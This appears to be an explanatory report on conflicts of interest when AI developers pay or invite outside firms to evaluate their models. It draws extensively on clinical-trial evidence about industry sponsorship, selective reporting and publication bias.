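# Conflicts of interest when AI developers pay outside firms to test their models

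## Who tests AI models for their developers, and when is there a conflict of interest?

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models from inside the company (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is funding the work itself.

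Before releasing a new general-purpose AI model, developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold. Their own staff do much of this work. For some of it they bring in an outside evaluator, a separate organisation that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. When the developer has requested the test and agreed the terms, it is a commissioned evaluation, whether or not the developer pays for it.

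Outside testing can help with two problems that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*: a developer judging the safety of its own model is also racing to get it to market, and people in close-knit teams tend to suppress their doubts. They also cite British and American government testers who found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But outside testers usually get access at the developer's invitation, and the developer often pays them, so they may face some of the same pressure.

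### The steps of a commissioned evaluation

OpenAI described its own process, and printed extracts from its contracts, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

The developer first decides whether to ask outsiders for help, whom to ask, and what to ask them to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three jobs an outside evaluator can do. It can check the developer's own tests, by rerunning them or reviewing the reasoning. It can apply its own methods, including red teaming, which means trying, with permission, to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. Or it can provide specialist knowledge that the developer's staff lack. The choice of job limits what the evaluator can find. A reviewer who only reads through the method may spot a badly designed test but, as the Forum notes, will miss errors that show up only when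 somebody runs it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, it chose to have outsiders review its worst-case tests instead of running their own. OpenAI's reason, which may well be right, was that few organisations beyond the big laboratories had the equipment and skill to run such tests.

OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI offers all of them compensation, as direct payment or free use of its models. The company says that payment never depends on the results. According to the printed extracts, the terms of the agreement are also confidential. Brundage and colleagues describe private, one-off contracts of this sort as normal practice.

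Then the developer gives the evaluator access to a version of the model, and the choice of version matters. It might be an early snapshot or close to the finished product. It might have its safeguards on, or be a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, however harmful. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached them, such as its written reasoning, or chain of thought. White-box access also covers the model's parameters and internal activity. OpenAI says it has given some testers models with fewer safeguards and others a view of the chain of thought. But according to Brundage and colleagues, black-box access was still the norm in January 2026, and early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch.

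The evaluator has the most control when it runs the tests, because it may pick the tasks, the scoring and the amount of elicitation (the effort, tools and prompting used to bring out the most a model can do). But it works on the developer's machines. Brundage and colleagues list problems including very low limits on how many queries a tester can send, faults that appear only after hours of running, and model updates during testing that invalidate earlier results. These problems can arise without ill will, but the developer decides how much to fix.

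OpenAI reviews the evaluator's draft and must approve it in writing before the evaluator publishes. The company says it is checking confidentiality and factual accuracy. The developer also writes its own summary for the system card, the report it publishes with a model, and decides how much space to give the outside test and whether to name the tester. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without saying who did it, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some evaluators also publish separate reports, as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have done on OpenAI's models.

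One more choice comes after publication: whether to invite the same evaluator back for the next model.

### The kinds of outside evaluator

Some firms test models as a business, and Accenture is now the most prominent. Developers also recruit individual experts. OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to test a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they devised themselves, and to rate how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Experts in this role answer a structured survey, and the developer draws the conclusion.

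Some evaluators decline payment from developers. OpenAI says that a few of its own do, depending on their philosophy about payment. A nonprofit can afford to do this if it has other funding. METR, which studies what AI models can do without human help, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still needs developers' cooperation, because donors can't give it access to a developer's staff and internal documents. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it drew on unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

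Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded and have had some of the deepest access to models so far. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, this access was also at the developers' discretion.

University researchers often test the same product that any customer can use. Nobody commissions this work, so they have no fee to lose and no draft to submit. However, they can test the model only after release and with its safeguards on. They also still depend on the developer to some extent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. The paper also distinguishes charity grants from free credits given by a model's provider, because the provider can withdraw the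 credits at any time.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, and may come from a firm or a nonprofit. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR.

### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Dennis Thompson (1993) defined it as a set of conditions under which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". His examples of a primary interest were a patient's welfare and the validity of research, and his example of a secondary interest was financial gain (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

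In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on this in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. It kept the distinction between primary and secondary interests and defined a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, so a conflict exists whether or not anyone is actually influenced. For an outside evaluator of AI, the primary interest is an accurate account of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The fee is a secondary interest. It is legitimate, since evaluators have to pay their staff, and becomes objectionable only when it outweighs accuracy.

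A conflict of interest therefore describes someone's situation, and saying that a paid evaluator has one is not an accusation. Bias is a skew in the results, and showing it requires evidence about those results. It can come from a conflict or from an honest mistake in method, and the committee notes that people may be swayed unconsciously. Fraud is deliberate deception, such as inventing data. The committee wanted different procedures for these problems. In its view, once a gift has distorted a judgement, the matter is no longer mainly a conflict of interest and may be malpractice, scientific misconduct or a kickback.

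Professionals often take offence anyway, and argue that they should be judged by their record or their work, not their finances. The committee replied that outsiders can hardly ever infer a person's motives from a long series of small decisions, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. It also replied that many people who depend on the work cannot judge it, and those who can may do so only after the damage has occurred. This second reply seems to fit AI testing even better than medicine, because the reader of a system card cannot rerun a test on a version of the model that the developer never released.

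A conflict of interest can look similar to what the committee calls a conflict of obligation, which is a clash between two duties. For example, an evaluator that finds a way around a model's safeguards against weapons questions owes the public both an honest report and some care not to reveal the method. So a gap in a published evaluation is not by itself a sign of a commercial motive.

### Fees, shares and access

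Conflicts of interest vary in severity. The committee judges how likely undue influence is by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. It judges the possible harm by what is at stake, how many people could be affected, and how accountable the professional is. These criteria help distinguish several kinds of ties that are easy to lump together.

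The most obvious financial interest is income from the current job. The committee sensibly advises measuring it against the recipient's usual income or budget, since a fee that is small for a global consultancy could fund a small laboratory for a year. OpenAI can promise that payment for a test won't depend on the result, but it is much harder to promise the same about future contracts. An evaluator with only one or two large customers has good reason to consider how its findings might affect repeat business.

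An evaluator's other commercial ties to a developer can be worth more than the testing fee. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to figures that Brundage and colleagues cite. Accenture has such ties with Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two companies had earlier agreed to invest jointly in a centre for new products based on Anthropic's models. An evaluator that owns shares in the developer has a more direct stake in the results, because a damaging finding could lower their value. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

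Access dependence, a tester's need for the developer's continued goodwill to get access to future models, involves no money but counts as a conflict of interest under the standard definitions. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about research that relies on industry resources, describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might put future access at risk. The Institute of Medicine committee included professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests, and *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* also counts avoiding harm as a benefit. Losing access to the newest models is a serious harm for an organisation that exists to test them. The dependence is well documented, but showing that it has softened a particular finding would require separate evidence.

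A testing firm that refuses the fee removes the first of these pressures but still depends on the developer for access. The committee observed that the more closely a study follows standard methods, the less room there is for improper influence. AI testing has few settled standards, so a tie to the developer can probably do more harm than a tie of the same size would in a routine laboratory assay. This is an inference from medicine, and nobody can yet quantify it.

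### Why clinical trials are the comparison

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by comparing it with something else. The terms used in trials apply fairly well to AI testing, though the matches in the last column are analogies and some are loose.

| Term | Meaning in a clinical trial | Nearest counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The company or body that funds the trial and usually shapes it | The developer that commissions the evaluation |
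| Protocol | The written plan: what the trial compares, in whom, how and for how long | The evaluation plan, where a written one exists |
| Endpoint | The outcome by which the trial judges success; the primary endpoint is the decisive one | The score or threshold at which a model counts as dangerous |
| Comparator | The older treatment or placebo that patients in the other group receive | An earlier model, or people working without AI |
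| Contract research organisation | A firm that runs trials for sponsors, for a fee | A paid outside evaluator |

Drug trials are the best-studied comparison, mainly because of the records they leave. There are many trials, and several may address nearly the same question about the same drug, some with the manufacturer's money and some without. Researchers commonly disclose their funding in the published papers, and public registries list trials before they begin, so outsiders can see which ones never reported results. These records made it possible to compare company-funded trials with the rest and find that the company-funded ones tend to favour the sponsor's product. AI evaluations have no comparable record so far, because there are only a handful of evaluators, most contracts are private, and developers replace their models within months.

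Conflicts of interest can also influence clinical trials and AI evaluations at similar points. The Institute of Medicine committee listed decisions that a trial's lead investigator makes, often out of sight: which patients are eligible, how to define the endpoints, whether to attribute a patient's illness to the treatment, which statistics to use and how to report the results. An AI evaluator makes similar decisions about tasks, thresholds, odd behaviour and scoring. However, an independent board often monitors a clinical trial, particularly when the results will go to the US drug regulator, whereas commissioned AI evaluations don't routinely have one.

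The comparison with drug trials is weakest when it comes to the result the sponsor wants. A drug company usually wants its trial to show an effect, which careless work tends to hide. A developer that commissions a test for dangerous abilities would mostly prefer that the model fail it, and careless work makes that result more likely. A closer parallel in medicine is the search for side effects, where the sponsor also hopes to find nothing.

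## How much more favourable are company-funded clinical trials?

Company-funded trials are about 27% more likely than other trials to find that the product works. This figure comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), a review of drug and device studies for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence.

Lundh and colleagues searched for papers up to 2015 that sorted trials by who paid for them and counted how many in each group favoured the product. They found 75 and pooled the figures where the papers reported them in compatible ways. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 75 papers together compare more than 8,000 trials.

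The 27% comes from a risk ratio of 1.27, which is one proportion divided by another. For example, suppose that 60 out of 100 trials with public or charitable funding find that a drug works. With a risk ratio of 1.27, about 76 out of 100 company-funded trials would find the same (60 × 1.27 = 76.2). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 1.17 to 1.37, which would give 70 to 82 trials. The company-funded group in this example has about 16 more successes, but readers can't tell from the ratio which trials those are.

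| Company-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding (concealing who gets which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

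Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. They describe the harms results as similar in company-funded and other trials, but the confidence interval is wide enough to be consistent with a large bias in either direction. They also could not estimate how much company funding inflates the size of a drug's effect, because the 19 papers on that question reported their results in forms too different to combine.

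The fourth row compares how often researchers' conclusions matched their results. If they matched in 90 out of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 out of 100 company-funded ones. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) found that trials with for-profit funding had about five times the odds of recommending the new drug as the treatment of choice. Neither the size of the drug's effect nor its side effects seemed to account for this. Systematic reviews, which pool the trials on a question, show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues) compared reviews with and without financial conflicts of interest and found that their results were similar, but the conflicted reviews reached favourable conclusions almost twice as often.

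An earlier estimate looks far larger than 1.27, mostly because it uses a different scale. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) pooled 18 comparisons and got an odds ratio of 4.05, with an interval from 2.98 to 5.51. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 60 successes in 100 trials are odds of 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 4.05 gives about 6.1, which is 86 successes in 100. Multiplying the 60 successes by 1.27 gives 76, so the fair comparison is between 86 and 76. Seven of the 18 comparisons also dealt with cost-effectiveness studies, which leave more room for judgement than a trial does. The estimate has been stable since then. The 2012 version of the Cochrane review put the ratio for efficacy at 1.24, from 14 papers covering 1,588 studies, according to *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*.

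### Fields with no clear difference

The pattern is absent or unclear in some fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical trials, of which five found a link between company funding and positive results and six did not.

Some of these null results are weak evidence against a funding effect. In hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports positive primary outcomes in 46.9% of company-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The ratio of 1.26 is almost exactly the Cochrane figure, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. For heart and circulation trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (2023) gives a ratio of 1.01 between the effects in company-funded trials and the others,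 which is almost no difference. But companies had funded 88% of those trials, so there were few others to compare them with.

*Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* provides a better null result. It compares 136 trials with industry funding to 220 without. The treatment showed a benefit in 44% of the industry-funded trials and 41% of the others. Those counts imply a risk ratio of about 1.06, with a rough interval from 0.84 to 1.34, so even this sample can't exclude 1.27. The two groups also tested different kinds of treatment, with drugs making up 77% of treatments in the industry-funded group and 44% in the other.

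Differences in what trials compare or measure may explain part of the gap between industry-funded and other trials in some studies. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) looked at trials of biologic drugs (medicines made from living cells) and found positive results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the rest. The figures were 85% and 71% among trials that compared the drug with another active treatment, and 89% and 80% among those that compared it with a placebo or nothing. Both gaps are narrower than the overall one, and either could be chance in groups that small. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, looked at trials published in three leading general medical journals from 2013 to 2015. They found higher odds of a favourable outcome in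 trials with for-profit funding, and they link this mainly to surrogate endpoints, which are stand-ins such as a cholesterol level in place of heart attacks.

The Cochrane estimate is still the standard reference despite this. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on writing trial protocols, cites the Cochrane figure for favourable conclusions.

### Passing the standard checks

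By the usual measures, companies don't run worse trials. Reviewers assess a trial against a "risk of bias" checklist, which covers whether chance decided who got the drug, whether staff could foresee the next patient's group, whether patients and doctors knew who was taking what (blinding), how many patients the researchers lost track of, and whether the paper leaves out outcomes that the researchers measured. Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies did better on blinding and about as well as others on the rest. In a 2003 review by Lexchin and colleagues, none of the 13 studies that compared methods found industry's to be poorer.

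A trial can pass every item on the checklist and still favour its sponsor, because the checklist only covers whether the trial answered its question properly. Someone judging a single study can't tell from the checklist whether the question was fair, or whether the company ran other trials of the same drug and never published them.

Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, said in a University of Sydney (2017) announcement that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias. Some of the same researchers have since built such a tool, which they describe in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues. Whether a tool should count funding depends on what causes the unexplained difference. Readers should discount the results if companies are biasing their trials, but not if companies just have better drugs.

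### Do companies pick likely winners?

The second possibility is the main objection to the Cochrane finding. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by Tamar Oostrom (2024), and a company has little reason to spend that on a drug it expects to fail. If companies are good at picking which drugs to test, their trials will succeed more often even if no one biases the results. The Cochrane review can't settle this, because it mostly compares trials of different drugs.

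Oostrom, an economist, compared trials that tested the same two drugs but had different funders, in a study published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. One example is the antidepressant Effexor, which Wyeth introduced in 1993. Effexor came out ahead of Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Effexor was the same molecule in all 17 trials, so Wyeth's skill at picking drugs can't explain the difference.

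Oostrom made this kind of comparison across 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. One example is paroxetine, another antidepressant, against a placebo. When paroxetine's maker was a sponsor, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment (their depression score fell by at least half), compared with 31% on the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. When the maker was not a sponsor, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two gaps, 14 points.

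A single pair is weak evidence, and only one of those paroxetine trials lacked the maker's sponsorship. Oostrom therefore combined all the pairs in a regression that gives each drug in each pair its own baseline, so the estimate comes only from differences in funding between trials of the same pair. A drug's reported advantage over the placebo or the weaker drug averaged 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results are spread). The maker's sponsorship added 0.17, about half of that average advantage. It also made the drug 28 percentage points more likely to be the best performer in its trial, compared with an overall average of 39%.

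The objection is partly right. Oostrom found that companies test more effective drugs than academics and governments do, and test them against weaker competitors. Both tendencies widen the gap in a simple comparison of company-funded trials with other trials, but they cannot produce a gap between trials of the same two drugs.

Timing might explain some of the difference. Within a pair, company-funded trials came about four years earlier, and a drug that did well by luck in its early trials would look worse later, whoever paid. Adjusting for the time since approval lowers the estimate from 0.17 to 0.14. Giving larger trials more weight lowers it to 0.10, and so does leaving out trials from before 1991. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which could be due to chance. Sponsorship still seems to matter, but for more recent trials a third of the average advantage is probably a better guess than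 half.

### Trials that never appeared

Oostrom attributes most of the effect to publication. A better result made publication more likely for drugs whose maker was a sponsor, but the link was weak for other drugs. When she added 77 unpublished trials to her data, the sponsorship effect shrank by 20%.

Many more trials were presumably missing from Oostrom's data. To estimate how many, she took 163 antidepressant trials entered in the US public registry between 2006 and 2010, and found results for only 23% of them in her data. That suggests her data included about one in four trials. If each unpublished trial in her data represents four, the sponsorship effect falls by about 50%. If every trial in her data represents four, and the missing ones all resemble the unpublished ones she had, the effect falls by about 90%.

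These three figures are not equally reliable. The 20% figure is based on trials whose results are known. To reach 90%, Oostrom had to count each unpublished trial 19 times, an exercise she calls "back-of-the-envelope". Unpublished trials clearly explain a good part of the effect, but whether they explain most of it depends on what the missing trials found.

The rest could come from how companies design and run their trials. The features that Oostrom could observe, such as dose, length and the patients' ages, explain about 4% of the effect, but the margin of error extends to 45%. Her method also can't measure the advantage a company gains by choosing a weak comparator, because it only compares trials that used the same comparator.

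If missing trials account for much of the sponsorship effect, making them visible should reduce it. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. Reporting laws and publishing habits were also changing in those years, so we can't attribute the whole drop to registration.

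### Does the funding cause the difference?

Lundh and colleagues write that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results and conclusions, but their own data show only an association. For psychiatric drugs, Oostrom provides a good deal of support for the causal claim. One of her comparisons is hard to explain unless money played some part. When she used only pairs in which every trial had industry funding, so that the change was often from one drug's maker to its rival, she found an effect of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for company funding versus none. A larger effect would be expected if each company's funding favoured its own drug, although the two estimates are too imprecise to be sure that they differ. Nobody assigned the funders at random, and the trials may still have differed in ways she couldn't observe, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

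It is less clear how far this extends beyond psychiatry, where doctors score patients on subjective scales. Researchers have also compared company-funded trials with others in the same meta-analysis, where treatments and patients are fairly similar. Across 2,725 trials in many areas of medicine, company funding was associated with treatment effects about 5% more favourable, measured in odds. The interval ran from 15% more favourable to 6% less, so the true average difference could be zero. This result may be smaller than the Cochrane figure because much of the 27% comes from which drugs companies test and what they test them against, and comparing trials within a meta-analysis removes much of that variation. The 27% doesn't separate the harmless choice of a good drug from the harmful choice of a weak comparator.

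Oostrom measured only how well drugs worked. Whether company funding hides harms is the closer parallel to testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but the Cochrane review had only four papers to pool on that question.

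## How do trial sponsors influence results without falsifying data?

A sponsor can bias a trial without falsifying data at almost any stage, from drafting the protocol to publishing the paper. It can set the rival drug's dose too high, choose an endpoint that is easy to improve, leave weak results out of the paper, or sign a contract that lets it withhold the paper. A company acting in good faith might do most of these things for ordinary reasons, so the evidence consists mostly of patterns across many trials and rarely establishes what happened in any one of them.

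### Designing the protocol

By the early 2000s, several companies were selling new schizophrenia drugs and testing them against each other, often with conflicting results. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of such trials, 33 of them company-funded. For 30 of the company-funded trials, they replaced the drug names in the abstract with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and both picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30.

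If two companies each pay for trials comparing their drugs, and each company's trials favor its own drug, the quality of the drugs can't explain both results. Heres and colleagues sorted 21 reports comparing pairs of antipsychotics by which of the two makers had paid, and only three went against the sponsor. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies and found that olanzapine worked better than risperidone and quetiapine. Some of the results favoring olanzapine in its maker's trials were therefore probably deserved, which makes the results favoring its rivals in their own makers' trials harder to explain.

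The doctors rated the wording of the abstracts as well as the results. Their six-point scale had no midpoint, so if an abstract described the two drugs as about equal, the doctors had to decide whether it presented the sponsor's drug as a mild success or a mild disappointment. The 27 wins may include some near-ties that the trials' authors described favorably.

Two members of the team then read the full reports, looking for decisions that could have helped the sponsor. The clearest examples involved doses. Studies from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more side effects without working better. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, but its competitors consistently used higher doses of the drug, sometimes up to 12 mg. One 28-week trial, described in *Discontinuation of treatment of schizophrenic patients is driven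 by poor symptom response*, compared olanzapine with risperidone at 4 to 12 mg. The 4 mg minimum also matters, because doctors in such a trial can't reduce the dose further for a patient who has side effects. Olanzapine doses were too low in several trials, which capped them at 15 mg although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

The length of a trial can also favour one drug. Doctors have to raise the dose of some antipsychotics in steps, while patients on others can start at the full dose. In a trial of a few weeks, patients whose dose is raised in steps may spend much of the time on too low a dose. Some longer trials ran for up to eight weeks and then continued for up to a year with only the patients who had responded, so the later results describe a group that was already doing well.

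Patients' treatment histories can also affect the results. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when companies began comparing newer drugs with it, so some people entering those trials might already have tried it without success. Including them would put risperidone at a disadvantage. Heres and colleagues found that reports seldom said whether the researchers had excluded such patients.

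A sponsor can also set a low standard for success. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and its protocol has to define "not much worse". Two trials in the collection accepted a drug as equivalent if it kept just over 60% of the rival's effect. If the rival lowered a symptom score by 20 points, the sponsor's drug would pass as long as the data ruled out a reduction smaller than about 12 points. A sponsor can also ask a question it already knows the answer to. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial on weight gain that compares a drug known to cause little weight gain with one known to cause a lot.

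None of this proves that the design decisions changed the results. The evidence that the results contradict each other is much stronger than the evidence for why they do. The two readers knew who had sponsored each trial, and the team calls its analysis speculative and most of the problems subtle. Only repeating a trial without the suspect feature would show whether that feature changed the result. Oostrom also estimates, roughly, that features such as dose and length explain little of the sponsorship effect.

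### Choosing the endpoint

Companies often have good reasons to use a surrogate endpoint such as cholesterol, which changes within weeks, while a trial that waits for heart attacks may need thousands of patients and several years. But a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient, and outsiders have trouble telling when this has happened. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021), a study of sponsors' rights, excluded trials that had only surrogate primary endpoints because judging them would have taken experts from many branches of medicine.

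A composite endpoint counts several kinds of event together, such as deaths, heart attacks and hospital admissions. This gives researchers more events to analyse, so they need fewer patients. It can also make a modest benefit sound like a large one. Imagine a trial with 1,000 patients in each group and no patient who has more than one event:

| Event | Older drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | 20 |
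| Heart attack | 30 | 30 |
| Hospital admission for chest pain | 100 | 60 |
| Composite | 150 | 110 |

The company could truthfully report that its drug cut "death, heart attack or hospital admission" by 27%, even though the drug prevented no deaths or heart attacks.

Most trials also measure many outcomes besides the primary endpoint, and some will look good by luck. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a drug with no effect would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 95% chance of showing nothing on a single endpoint. If the trial has ten endpoints and they are independent, the chance of showing nothing on all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. That leaves a 40% chance of at least one false positive:

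1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Half of these false positives would make the drug look worse than its comparator, so a sponsor would have little use for them. The chance of at least one false positive that makes the drug look better is about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

Endpoints in real trials are rarely independent. Patients who sleep better often report better moods too, so a false positive on one endpoint makes a false positive on the other more likely. This positive correlation lowers the chance of getting at least one false positive. Assuming normally distributed test statistics, the chance for ten endpoints falls from 40% to about 29% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and to about 13% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Ten perfectly correlated endpoints amount to a single test, with a 5% chance of a false positive. But correlated endpoints may also produce several false positives at once, which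 readers may mistake for separate pieces of evidence.

Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence on each endpoint, such as a 0.5% significance threshold for each of ten endpoints. Heres and colleagues found a research group that made such a correction in one study of patients' mental abilities but not in a comparable one. Alternatively, researchers can name one primary endpoint in the protocol and judge the trial by it, but this works only if they don't change the endpoint after seeing the data.

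### Switching endpoints

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) checked whether researchers keep to their primary endpoints by comparing 102 trial protocols with the papers that followed. Two Danish ethics committees had approved the protocols in 1994 and 1995. The typical trial had 27 outcomes. If these were all independent, a useless drug would have about a 75% chance of at least one false positive.

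Of the 82 trials that named a primary endpoint in the protocol or the paper, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the two. In 26 trials the researchers demoted a primary endpoint, and in 20 they left one out of the paper. In 12 they promoted a lesser endpoint to primary, and in 11 they introduced a primary endpoint that the protocol did not mention. Some trials had more than one of these changes. None of the papers disclosed the changes.

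The evidence that researchers were swapping failures for successes is mixed. The changes favoured significant results in 16 trials and non-significant results in 14, and in the rest the direction was mixed or unclear. Some protocols had simply been vague. In a trial meant to show that two drugs are equivalent, the sponsor may also want a non-significant difference.

The evidence is stronger on which outcomes researchers report in full. Within a trial, statistically significant results on how well the treatment worked had 2.4 times the odds of being fully reported compared with nonsignificant ones. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a trial that fully reports 71% of its significant outcomes and 50% of the others. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* lists four studies that tested for this link, and all four found it, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 4.7.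 Asking researchers does not reliably reveal unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who answered a questionnaire from Chan and colleagues, 42 at first denied having any, but all 42 had some.

Chan and colleagues found no significant link between the size of this bias and who had funded the trial. Industry was the only funder of 61% of the trials with a discrepancy in the primary endpoint and 49% of those without, a gap that could easily be chance. Government-funded trials have the same problem. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* describes one group of 48 in which 42 had at least one unreported outcome on how well the treatment worked. Researchers have their own reasons to want a striking result. In *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, they said they left outcomes out because space was short or because the results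 lacked clinical importance or statistical significance. Removing the sponsor's money would therefore probably not end selective reporting.

### Publishing some trials and not others

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more complete record of drug trials than medical journals do. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it plans to rely on and say in advance how it will analyse them. It must then give the FDA the results of that analysis and the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with the journals for 74 company-sponsored trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total.

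| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Appeared as positive | Appeared as not positive | Never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the published papers, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared successful, but the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) successful.

The 11 trials in the second row that were published as positive had all missed their primary endpoint. Nine of the papers left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a positive result on another outcome. The numbers in such a paper can all be correct, but readers cannot tell that the trial failed by its own standard.

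Turner and colleagues also measured how much this inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. The average advantage over a placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. The average in the FDA's data rises to 0.37 if only the trials that reached a journal are counted. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the inflation, and the way researchers wrote up the published ones accounts for about 0.04. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data.

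Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The *Systematic Review* cites two studies that followed up unpublished research and found that 97% to 99% of it had never been submitted, which suggests that journal rejection is not the main cause. This doesn't show that sponsors suppressed the research, because researchers may not submit a dull result if they expect a rejection.

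A journal article can report a failed trial honestly and still have a misleading abstract. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. It found 15 negative trials that journals reported as negative, but the abstracts for five of them still concluded that the treatment was effective.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had now accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, and the inflation had halved to about 0.05. The improvement came after new rules on registering trials. Six negative trials were still unpublished. The other two had tested desvenlafaxine, and neither had found a significant benefit. They were published only in a paper that combined them and changed the planned method of handling patients who dropped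 out. The combined result was significant and appeared in the abstract, while the separate results first appeared on the fifth page of the results section. Pooling alone would not have produced a significant result, because the benefit was not significant when Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method.

Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* made a similar comparison and found that only four of 24 trials were unpublished, and that antipsychotics appeared only slightly more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files.

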